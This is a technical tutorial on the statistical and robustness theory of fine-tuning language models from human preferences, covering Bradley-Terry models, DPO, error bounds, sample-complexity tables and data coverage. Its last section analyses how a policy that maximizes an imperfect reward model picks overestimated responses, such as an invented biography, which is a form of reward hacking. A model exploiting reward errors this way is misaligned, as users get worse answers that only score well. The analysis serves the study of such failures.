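# Statistical and Robustness Theory of Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences

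## Learning from comparisons: the procedure and what an error bound states

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of documents. This gives it broad knowledge but does not make it answer questions well, and nobody has a formula for a good answer that developers could train it on. But people can usually tell which of two answers they like better, and fine-tuning from human preferences relies on that ability. Labelers compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind of response labelers choose. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a function that scores responses, to the comparisons. They then train the language model to earn high scores.

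*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of learning behavior from preferences to two independent papers published in 2011. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT made this the standard method for fine-tuning language models. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025).

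In 2026, learning from comparisons is one of several training stages. Lambert (November 2026 edition) places most of the current innovation in verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs the code. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes these rewards as cheaper and less subjective than the alternatives in mathematics and code. But they require an outcome that a program can check, so they don't work for qualities such as tone or tact. *JudgmentBench* (2026) reports that the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks without such an outcome are preferences and rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for scoring a response.

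Many of the comparisons now come from other models. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. He adds that AI labels have not fully replaced human ones. Some recipes collect no new human labels. The RLHF stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, took only prompts from a public preference dataset and used an openly available reward model for every score. The mathematics below is the same whoever does the labeling. With an AI judge, however, the procedure estimates the judge's reward, and more labels from the judge cannot close a gap between that reward and people's.

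### One prompt, two responses

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. The prompt, $x$, asks who the South African president is. One response, $y_1$, is only the name Jacob Zuma. The other, $y_2$, says that Cyril Ramaphosa was president as of the model's last update and suggests checking a current source. The labeler preferred $y_2$, and that choice is the label.

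The reward $r^*(x,y)$ is an unobserved number that measures how good response $y$ is to prompt $x$. A policy $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference fine-tuning. Suppose that these two responses are the only possible ones, with true rewards of 1 and 3, and that the reference policy gives the worse one 80% of the time.

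Theorists usually treat a whole response as one action, because labelers judge finished responses rather than individual tokens, and the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the model just wrote. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, therefore begin with a contextual bandit, a one-step decision problem in which a prompt arrives, the policy picks a response and a single reward follows. *From r to Q* (2024) gives a finer description, in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token.

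This simplification makes the set of actions enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, so no dataset can cover each one. Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is linear, $r_\theta(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a list of $d$ numbers that a pretrained network computes from the prompt and response. Learning the reward then means learning the $d$ weights in $\theta$. Liu and colleagues list $d=768$ for the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 for LLaMA 7B.

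### The Bradley-Terry model and what comparisons can reveal

The Bradley-Terry model links rewards to labels. It assumes that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their rewards:

$$P(y_2 \succ y_1 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r^*(x,y_2)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}+e^{r^*(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_2)-r^*(x,y_1)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two answers have rewards of 1 and 3, a labeler picks the better one with probability $\sigma(2)\approx 0.88$, so about one labeler in eight picks the worse answer even when labelers behave exactly as the model assumes.

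Adding a constant $c(x)$ to every reward for this prompt multiplies each exponential by $e^{c(x)}$, which cancels from the fraction. Rewards of 101 and 103 therefore also give 0.88, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such a shift does not change the best policy either, so it is harmless for training. However, it makes comparing the learned scores of answers to two different prompts meaningless. Zhu and colleagues require the entries of $\theta$ to sum to zero so that there is a single $\theta$ to estimate.

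Doubling both rewards raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.98, so the scale of the reward matters, although *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) calls the reward scale-free because only differences count. The formula fixes the amount of noise in the labels, which makes the log-odds of a preference the reward's unit.

Given $n$ comparisons, with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the other, the usual estimate is the reward function under which the observed labels are most probable. Finding it means minimizing the logistic loss

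$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

If 88 of 100 labelers chose the Ramaphosa answer, the loss is smallest at a difference of $\log(88/12)\approx 1.99$, close to the true value of 2.

### From a reward to a policy

Maximizing the learned reward outright would push the policy toward responses unlike any that labelers saw, where the reward model may be wrong. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

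$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the new policy produces, in nats (units of the natural logarithm), and $\beta>0$ sets its price. The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

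We can see why by taking the log of this formula, solving for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective, which for each prompt becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$.

In the example with $\beta=1$, the probability of the better answer rises from 20% to about 65%, at a KL divergence of 0.47 nats. With $\beta=0.5$ it reaches 93%, and with $\beta=4$ only 29%. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, its probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

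### Direct preference optimization in three lines

The sum $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a real model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that comparisons make it unnecessary. Write $h_\pi(x,y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the log-ratio of a policy to the reference policy. Then solve the closed form for the reward, subtract the rewards of the two responses, and put the difference into the logistic loss:

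$$r(x,y)=\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\,\big[h_{\pi^*}(x,y_w)-h_{\pi^*}(x,y_l)\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_{\pi_\theta}(x_i,y_{w,i})-h_{\pi_\theta}(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]\Big)$$

$Z(x)$ cancels in the second line because both responses answer the same prompt. The third line replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and sums over the $n$ comparisons. The result is an ordinary classification loss, and training requires neither a separate reward model nor sampling from the policy.

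In the example, at $\beta=1$, the log-ratio is 1.18 for the better answer and −0.82 for the worse one. Their difference is 2, which equals the reward gap, as derived. The proof that every reward function can be represented this way, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, requires $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)>0$ for every response.

### How to read an error bound

Most theorems bound the suboptimality of a learned policy $\hat\pi$, defined as $J(\pi^\circ)-J(\hat\pi)$ for some comparison policy $\pi^\circ$. Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected true reward of a policy $\pi$ over prompts and the policy's responses.

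Suboptimality depends on the choice of $\pi^\circ$. Against a policy that always gives the Ramaphosa answer, the $\beta=1$ solution above has a suboptimality of 0.70. That solution used the true rewards, so the whole gap comes from the KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues compare with the policy that always picks the response with the highest true reward, and note that their guarantee also holds against any other fixed policy.

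In a typical result, suboptimality after $n$ comparisons is at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The probability is over the randomness in the data. (In Zhu and colleagues' basic lemma, only the labels are random; the prompts and responses are fixed.) If $\delta=0.05$ and someone repeated the data collection and training many times, suboptimality would exceed $\epsilon$ in at most about one run in twenty, but the theorem doesn't limit how large it could be in those runs. The bound $\epsilon$ applies to the average over prompts, so an average gap of 0.1 could come from a gap of 10 on one prompt in a hundred and none on the rest.

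For a cautious variant of the standard estimate, and provided that the data cover the responses of a good policy, Zhu and colleagues prove a bound of the form

$$\text{suboptimality}\ \le\ C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, while increasing the confidence takes few additional ones. If $C$ were 1, then $d=4{,}096$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$ would require about 410,000 comparisons, and tightening $\delta$ to 0.001 would add only about 400 more. But the theorem does not give $C$ a value. If it were 3, the requirement would be nine times as large, about 3.7 million. The formula is therefore a poor basis for setting a labeling budget, though it is useful for learning how the error scales.

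This upper bound applies to one algorithm on every problem that meets the assumptions. A minimax lower bound applies to all algorithms: for any algorithm, there is some problem in the family on which its error is at least a stated amount. Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$. It matches the upper bound in $d$ and $n$, so no algorithm can improve on that rate across the whole family. Another algorithm could still do much better on a particular dataset, because the lower bound describes only the hardest problems.

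Asymptotic statements describe the limit as $n$ grows. Typically they show that $\sqrt n(\hat\theta-\theta^*)$ approaches a normal distribution with a known covariance. The constants are exact, but the result guarantees nothing at any given $n$. Suppose labelers compare only the two presidential answers. With 100 labels, the limiting formula gives the estimated reward difference a standard error of about 0.31, which is approximately right. With 10 labels it gives 0.98, but there is a 28% chance that all ten labelers agree, which makes the estimated difference infinite.

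Comparing two upper bounds is a poor way to compare two algorithms. When labelers rank $K$ responses, one can fit the full ranking or, as InstructGPT's developers did, split it into pairs. Zhu and colleagues show that the full-ranking method performs better asymptotically, even though their upper bound for it has an extra factor of $K^4$ under the square root. They attribute the discrepancy to a loose proof.

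### Four sources of error

Estimation error comes from having finitely many noisy labels, and it shrinks with more comparisons. If 84 of the 100 labelers had preferred the better answer instead of 88, the estimated difference would have been 1.66.

More labels do not reduce approximation error, which arises when the true reward or the best policy lies outside the family of functions that developers fit. A reward model whose features captured only length and tone could not distinguish a correct name from a wrong one, however many labels it received, though a richer model could.

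Misspecification, in the broad sense, covers any case in which no member of the assumed class matches how the data arise, including the one just described. In some cases the Bradley-Terry formula itself is false, and a richer reward function does not help. Detecting this takes at least three responses, because with only two, some reward difference reproduces any preference rate strictly between 0 and 1. For example, if labelers prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C 84% of the time. If the true figure is 60%, no rewards fit all three rates.

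Optimization error is the difference between the best value of the training objective and the value reached when training stops. In the $\beta=1$ example, a policy that gives the better answer 60% of the time instead of the optimal 65% has an objective only 0.005 below the maximum. Nobody knows the optimum for a large network, so the error can't be measured this way.

Zhu and colleagues bound only the estimation error. They set the other three errors to zero by assuming that the reward is exactly linear in known features, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the policy exactly maximizes its objective. They acknowledge in a footnote that fixing the features is itself a simplification, because in InstructGPT the features can also change during reward training.

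## How many comparisons it takes to estimate a reward

If the features are fixed, the reward is linear in them and labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, then estimating the reward is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Call the two responses in comparison $i$ $a_i$ and $b_i$, let $t_i$ be 1 if the labeler prefers $a_i$ and 0 otherwise, and subtract one response's features from the other's:

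$$z_i=\phi(x_i,a_i)-\phi(x_i,b_i),\qquad P(t_i=1)=\sigma(\theta^{*\top}z_i).$$

Liu and colleagues describe the fit as a logistic regression on feature differences. The regression has no intercept, because swapping the two responses must also swap their probabilities. Any feature with the same value for both responses cancels. If labelers only compared answers of equal length, for example, their labels would contain no information about the weight on length.

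### Measuring error on the compared pairs

The $d\times d$ matrix

$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_iz_i^\top$$

records which feature differences occur in the data and how often. Theorists call it the covariance matrix of the feature differences, although nobody subtracts the mean. Let $\Delta=\hat\theta-\theta^*$ be the error in the estimated weights. Its length in the norm defined by $\Sigma$ is

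$$\|\Delta\|_\Sigma=\sqrt{\Delta^\top\Sigma\Delta}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\Delta^\top z_i)^2}.$$

Since $\Delta^\top z_i$ is the error in the estimated reward difference for pair $i$, this is the root-mean-square error over only the pairs in the dataset.

Suppose the question about the South African president has three possible answers: A gives the right name, B gives the wrong one, and C is a refusal. Each answer has its own feature, so $\theta$ lists the three rewards, and the true rewards are 1, −1 and 0. If labelers compare only A with B, the norm reduces to the error in the difference between those two rewards. An estimate of −1, −3 and 4 then has zero error, because it correctly puts A two points above B. But it also puts the refusal five points above the correct answer, when it should be one point below. More comparisons of A with B would not rule this estimate out, and a policy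 that picks the highest-scoring response would always refuse.

Comparing B with C as well fixes the problem in principle, because A's advantage over C is the sum of two differences that labelers have tested. How well this works depends on how the comparisons are split between the two pairs. If 99% are between A and B and 1% are between B and C, the overall error can be 0.1 even when the error on the difference between B and C is 1.

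When each response has its own feature, $\Sigma$ is, up to scaling, the Laplacian of a graph whose nodes are responses and whose edges are comparisons. For this case, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved tight upper and lower bounds that depend on the Laplacian's eigenvalues. If the graph is connected, the comparisons determine every reward up to a shared constant, and requiring the rewards to sum to zero fixes that constant.

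### The estimation lemma

Zhu and colleagues extended the upper bound to arbitrary feature vectors. Suppose that every feature vector has length at most $L$ and that the estimate, like the true $\theta^*$, must have length at most $B$. Let $D$ be the largest reward difference that these limits allow for any pair. Then for any $\lambda>0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\ \le\ C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}+\lambda B^2},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{D}+e^{-D}}.$$

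$C$ is again unspecified. The $\lambda$ terms account for directions about which the comparisons give no information. In those directions, the error is bounded only because both weight vectors have length at most $B$. If the comparisons cover every direction, $\lambda$ can be zero and the bound has order $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/(\gamma^2n)}$.

The proof combines facts about the shape of the loss and the noise in the labels. For simplicity, we assume that $\lambda=0$ and $\Sigma$ is invertible.

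The second derivative of the logistic loss is $\frac1n\sum_i\sigma'(\theta^\top z_i)\,z_iz_i^\top$, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the sigmoid. No slope is below $\gamma$, so the loss curves upward at least as fast as $\gamma\Sigma$ in every direction. Moving from $\theta^*$ to $\theta^*+\Delta$ therefore raises the loss by at least $\frac\gamma2\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2$ more than the gradient at $\theta^*$ alone would predict. But $\hat\theta$ minimizes the loss, so its loss is no higher than that of $\theta^*$. The gradient must make up the difference:

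$$\frac\gamma2\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2\ \le\ -\nabla\mathcal L(\theta^*)^\top\Delta\ \le\ \|\nabla\mathcal L(\theta^*)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\,\|\Delta\|_\Sigma.$$

Dividing by $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$ bounds the error by $2/\gamma$ times the size of the gradient at the true weights.

That gradient is pure noise. It equals $-\frac1n\sum_i\big(t_i-\sigma(\theta^{*\top}z_i)\big)z_i$, and each term in parentheses is a label minus its own probability, which averages zero. The variance of a yes-or-no label is at most 1/4, so the expected squared size of the gradient is at most

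$$\frac{1}{4n^2}\sum_i z_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}z_i=\frac{1}{4n}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma)=\frac{d}{4n}.$$

So each of the $d$ directions contributes the same amount of noise. A standard concentration inequality turns this average into a bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$, which adds the $\log(1/\delta)$ term. Zhu and colleagues add that the argument still works if training stops slightly above the minimum loss, with an extra term for the excess loss.

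### The exponential cost of a wide reward range

The slope of the sigmoid is $\sigma'(z)=1/(2+e^z+e^{-z})$. It is 1/4 at zero and shrinks roughly like $e^{-|z|}$. The constant $\gamma$ is the slope at the largest allowed difference.

When the slope is small, a change in the reward difference barely changes the probability of each label. If two responses have equal rewards, the first wins half the time, and if its reward is higher by 1, it wins 73% of the time, so a few dozen labels can usually tell these cases apart. If its reward is higher by 5, it loses about 6.7 times per thousand, and if higher by 6, about 2.5 times. Telling these cases apart takes thousands of labels because losses are so rare. Liu and colleagues likewise point out that a comparison with a nearly certain outcome contributes very little Fisher information, which measures how much one observation narrows down a parameter.

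Now take $d=4{,}096$, a target error of 0.1, $\delta=0.05$ and $\lambda=0$, and set $C=1$. Solving the lemma for $n$ gives $(d+\log(1/\delta))/(0.01\,\gamma^2)$.

| Largest difference $D$ | How often the better response wins at that difference | Smallest slope $\gamma$ | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.1 × 10⁷ |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 3.7 × 10⁷ |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 2.0 × 10⁸ |
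| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 9.3 × 10⁹ |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ |

The earlier figure of 410,000 folded $\gamma$ into the constant. Once $D$ is large, each additional point multiplies the count by about $e^2\approx7.4$.

Authors define the range differently, so their exponents are easy to misread. The lemma is printed with $LB$ where the table has $D$, but its proof derives $2LB$, because rewards between $-LB$ and $LB$ can differ by that much. In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) define $\kappa$ as the largest value of $1/\sigma'$ over differences up to $r_{\max}$, but print it with $2r_{\max}$ in the exponent. In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) note that $\kappa$ exceeds 22,000 when rewards run from −5 to 5. This case matches the last row of the table,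 since such rewards can differ by 10. Confusing a range of 5 with a range of 10 changes the number of comparisons from billions to hundreds of trillions.

### How much of the cost is real

Part of the exponential factor is unavoidable. Suppose labelers compare a single pair of responses whose true rewards differ by 5, and we want to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.1. The limiting formula gives about 15,000 labels, compared with 400 for two equally good responses. The lemma's $1/\gamma^2$ would give 2.3 million.

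The difference comes from a shortcut in the proof. Labels on a lopsided pair are nearly always the same, so they add little noise to the gradient, but the proof bounds their noise as if the pair were even. It therefore combines the smallest possible slope with the largest possible noise, which never occur together. In the limit of many comparisons, the squared error is at most about $d/(\gamma n)$, with one power of $\gamma$ instead of two, which reduces the $D=5$ row from 9.3 billion to about 62 million. If every compared pair had a true difference of exactly 1, the figure would be about 2 million, even if the model allowed larger differences. The minimax lower bound that Zhu and colleagues prove for policies contains no $\gamma$, so it does not show that the factor in their upper bound is necessary. Some algorithms that choose which pairs to compare during training avoid most of that factor.

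A wide range can also make estimation fail when there are few labels. According to *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024), a stronger signal makes it more likely that some weight vector predicts every label in the dataset correctly. Scaling that vector up then keeps improving the fit, so no finite estimate exists. Zhu and colleagues prevent this by limiting the length of $\theta$ to $B$, but a larger $B$ also makes $D$ larger and the guarantee weaker.

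The dimension $d$ can also overstate the difficulty. With $\lambda>0$, the trace in the proof becomes $\sum_j\mu_j/(\mu_j+\lambda)$, where $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_d$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$, and Zhu and colleagues replace this sum with $d$ only at the end. Suppose 100 eigenvalues equal 1 and the other 3,996 equal 0.0001. With $\lambda=0.01$, the sum is about 139, while $d$ is 4,096. However, a positive $\lambda$ also adds the term $\lambda B^2$, which is small only if the true weight vector is not too long. Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie near a low-dimensional surface, so eigenvalues like those in the example are plausible.

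An experiment on real preference data shows how far the worst case can be from practice. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) fitted linear rewards on the 4,096 frozen features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model. They fitted one reward to each of four public datasets, using 10,000 comparisons each time, which is fewer than three per weight and about a thousandth of the count in the table's first row. Tested on the same held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets, the rewards picked the better response 74% to 82% of the time.

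This does not contradict the lemma, which is an upper bound and concerns the size of reward differences. Accuracy only requires the right sign, and large differences are the hardest to measure but the easiest to rank. At a true difference of 5, a single label is right 99.3% of the time. The counts in the table therefore don't reliably predict how many labels a project will need, but they show how quickly that number grows if the sizes of near-certain preferences must be accurate. The experiment's test labels came from another reward model, so its results measure agreement with that model, not with people.

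The same experiment suggests that the choice of pairs matters as well as their number. Pukdee and colleagues define a dataset's connectivity using the ratio of how much two reward functions disagree on the compared pairs to how much they disagree on the test responses. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio over all pairs of reward functions. For linear rewards it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, so it is low when the compared responses barely differ along some direction that matters in the test. The SHP dataset had about 18 times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF, which concentrates on safety, and gave 78% accuracy compared with 75%, even though its fitted reward differences were smaller. This is weak evidence, because the experiment used only four datasets and they differ in many other ways. In simulations that varied the pairs and kept the reward fixed, low connectivity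 reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

### Rankings of several responses

Labelers often rank $K$ responses to a prompt instead of comparing two. The usual model, Plackett-Luce, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeler picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on, each time with probability proportional to $e^{r}$:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

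For answers A, B and C with rewards of 1, −1 and 0, the correct order (A, C, B) has a probability of $0.665\times0.731\approx0.49$. With $K=2$, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

Maximizing this likelihood and splitting each ranking into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs both give estimates that converge to the true weights. Splitting works because any two responses in a Plackett-Luce ranking follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same rewards. With unlimited data, the loss on each pair is therefore a constant plus the KL divergence between the true and fitted preference probabilities, which is zero at the true reward. Zhu and colleagues show that this also holds for nonlinear rewards.

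The split estimate is less efficient because it treats the pairs as independent. If a labeler ranks A above C and C above B, then A must be above B, but the split loss counts this third result as new evidence. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a robotics paper that fits rewards to rankings, describes splitting as keeping the data but discarding the joint structure of the ranking. When the model is true, maximum likelihood has the smallest asymptotic variance of any estimator of this general kind, so using the full ranking likelihood is asymptotically at least as efficient as splitting.

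The loss from splitting is modest, though. When all $K$ responses are equally good and each has its own feature, a full ranking gives the same asymptotic variance as $2(K-1-\frac12-\dots-\frac1K)$ independent comparisons of random pairs, while knowing only the winner is equivalent to $2(K-1)/K$ comparisons.

| Responses ranked | Pairs after splitting | Worth of a full ranking, in independent comparisons | Extra rankings needed if split | Worth of the winner alone |
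|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 4% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 6% | 1.5 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 14% | 1.8 |

Splitting rankings of nine into pairs and reporting the number of pairs as the sample size would thus overstate the evidence by a factor of about three. The finite-sample bounds do not capture any of this. The bound for the split estimate has the same form as the bound for pairs, except that $n$ counts rankings, so it does not improve as $K$ grows.

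Zhu and colleagues compared the two estimates in a simulation. They drew three-dimensional features and true weights from a normal distribution, generated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine responses, and fitted both estimates. Both errors fell as the number of rankings grew. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine responses than with four, as expected from the table. Since the rankings came from the Plackett-Luce model, the simulation doesn't show which method works better when people's rankings don't follow that model. It is also doubtful that people can rank nine responses carefully, so Zhu and colleagues restrict their theory to small $K$ and cite advice to use no more than seven options.

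The last column of the table matches a result from a different setting. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) considers a learner that repeatedly chooses a set of items to show, to find one close to the best. If the learner sees only the winner of each set, the number of rounds it needs has the same order as with pairs, however large the sets are. It needs fewer rounds if it sees a ranking of the top few items.

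### Rewards that are not linear

For other reward functions, $d$ may not mean anything, and the number of comparisons depends instead on how many functions the developer is choosing among. Suppose the true reward is one of $M$ candidates. A wrong candidate can fit the labels better than the true one by luck, but the probability of this falls exponentially in $n$ times the squared error of its preference probabilities. Adding these probabilities over all $M$ candidates shows that $n$ must grow in proportion to $\log M+\log(1/\delta)$. Converting an error in probability to an error in reward requires dividing by the slope of the sigmoid, which again introduces a factor of $1/\gamma^2$. With all constants set to 1, $D=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and a target error of 0.1, a million candidates would require about 43,000 comparisons, and a billion would require about 61,000.

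The size of an infinite class can be measured by its covering number, which is the number of functions needed for every member of the class to be within a small distance of one of them. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) uses a closely related quantity, the bracketing number. For linear rewards, its logarithm has order $d\log(BL/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the distance, because a fine grid on $d$ weights has a number of points exponential in $d$. The general theory therefore recovers the linear result up to a logarithmic factor. It also improves on the linear result in one respect, because the exponential factor depends on the range of rewards in the class, $r_{\max}$, which can be much smaller than the product of the two length limits.

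Ben Yahmed and colleagues use the same idea to decide which reward functions remain plausible, keeping every function whose log-likelihood is close enough to the maximum. In their result, the allowed gap is at least $60(2S+1)$ times the logarithm of the covering number when rewards lie between $-S$ and $S$, so the multiplier is 660 when $S=5$. Proofs of this kind rarely support a constant as small as $C=1$, though that value is convenient in a numerical example.

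Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound for any bounded class of reward functions that contains the true reward, including neural networks. The bound uses the class's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels, divided by the connectivity of the data. This complexity typically falls like $1/\sqrt n$, and here it bounds the squared error, so halving the error would take 16 times as many comparisons instead of four. The error fell even more slowly in one of their simulations, which fitted a two-layer network to labels that followed the Bradley-Terry model. Going from 128 comparisons to 131,072 reduced the error in the reward from 0.24 to 0.10, while a $1/\sqrt n$ rate would have divided it by 32. The true scores lay between −1 and 1, which limits the error when there is little data, and the fixed training schedule may have kept the error from falling further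 as data was added.

In practice, developers usually train the whole network, as Liu and colleagues describe, so the features are rarely fixed. Zhu and colleagues extend their lemma to smooth nonlinear rewards, but the bound gains a term that depends on how sharply the reward curves as the weights change, and this term does not shrink as $n$ grows. They leave removing it as an open problem. A bound based on covering numbers avoids that term, but for a smooth network the logarithm of the covering number grows roughly with the number of trainable weights. Replacing 4,096 with 7 billion would multiply every count in the first table by about 1.7 million.

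## Why an accurate reward model can still produce a bad policy

The bounds in the previous section limit the reward model's error on the pairs that labelers compared. Policy training then favors responses with high scores, and a score can be high because the response is good or because the reward model overestimates it.

Suppose a prompt has 1,001 possible responses. One has a true reward of 2, and the reward model scores it exactly. The other 1,000 have a true reward of 0, and their scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of those 1,000 scores averages about 3.2, so a policy that picks the highest-scoring response almost always picks one with a true reward of 0 and loses 2 points of reward. If 99% of the data were about the good response, the reward model's root-mean-square error on the data would be only 0.1.

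### From error on the data to suboptimality

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so it helps to measure each policy against the reference policy. Let $A(\pi)=J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ be a policy's true advantage, and let $\hat A(\pi)$ be the same quantity under the learned reward. For a learned policy $\hat\pi$ and any comparison policy $\pi^\circ$,

$$J(\pi^\circ)-J(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{A(\pi^\circ)-\hat A(\pi^\circ)}_{\text{underestimate of }\pi^\circ}+\underbrace{\hat A(\pi^\circ)-\hat A(\hat\pi)}_{\le\,0}+\underbrace{\hat A(\hat\pi)-A(\hat\pi)}_{\text{overestimate of }\hat\pi}.$$

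If $\hat\pi$ is greedy, meaning that it maximizes the learned reward, the middle difference is never positive. The suboptimality of $\hat\pi$ is then at most the amount by which the learned reward underestimates $\pi^\circ$ plus the amount by which it overestimates $\hat\pi$.

Now suppose that both responses in each pair come independently from the reference policy, and let $\epsilon$ be the root-mean-square error in the reward differences of such pairs. Then every policy satisfies

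$$|\hat A(\pi)-A(\pi)|\ \le\ \epsilon\sqrt{\frac{C^\pi-1}{2}},\qquad C^\pi=\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

For each prompt, the error in the advantage is the covariance, under the reference policy, between the reward error and the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so it cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations. Averaged over prompts, the variance of the ratio is $C^\pi-1$ and the variance of the reward error is $\epsilon^2/2$.

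*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses the density-ratio coverage coefficient, $C^\pi$, to measure how well the data represent a policy. It equals 1 for the reference policy. For a policy that always gives the same response to a prompt, it is one divided by the reference policy's probability of that response. Some theorems replace the average ratio with its largest value, which is never smaller, as Jiang and Xie (2025) do in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*.

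### Single-policy and all-policy coverage

The earlier question about the South African president had answers A (the right name), B (the wrong name) and C (a refusal), and we now add D, a long invented biography. For each answer, the table shows the coverage coefficient of the policy that always gives it, and how large the error in a reward model's estimate of that policy's advantage could be when $\epsilon=0.1$.

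| Answer | True reward | Share under the reference policy | Coverage coefficient | Largest error in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | 2 | 0.07 |
| B | −1 | 30% | 3.3 | 0.11 |
| C | 0 | 19.9% | 5.0 | 0.14 |
| D | −1 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 2.23 |

Single-policy coverage means the coefficient is small for one good policy, here the one that always answers A. All-policy coverage means it is small for every policy training could produce. The data in the table meet the first condition but not the second, because D appears in only about one pair in 500. A reward model that scored A, B and C perfectly but gave D a score of 1.2 would have $\epsilon\approx0.098$, and the greedy policy would always answer D.

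All-policy coverage is unattainable for language models. If a prompt has $K$ possible responses, at least one has a probability of $1/K$ or less in the data, so the policy that always gives that response has a coverage coefficient of at least $K$. $K$ is enormous even for short responses. Assumptions about the reward can make the requirement much weaker, as with the linear rewards below.

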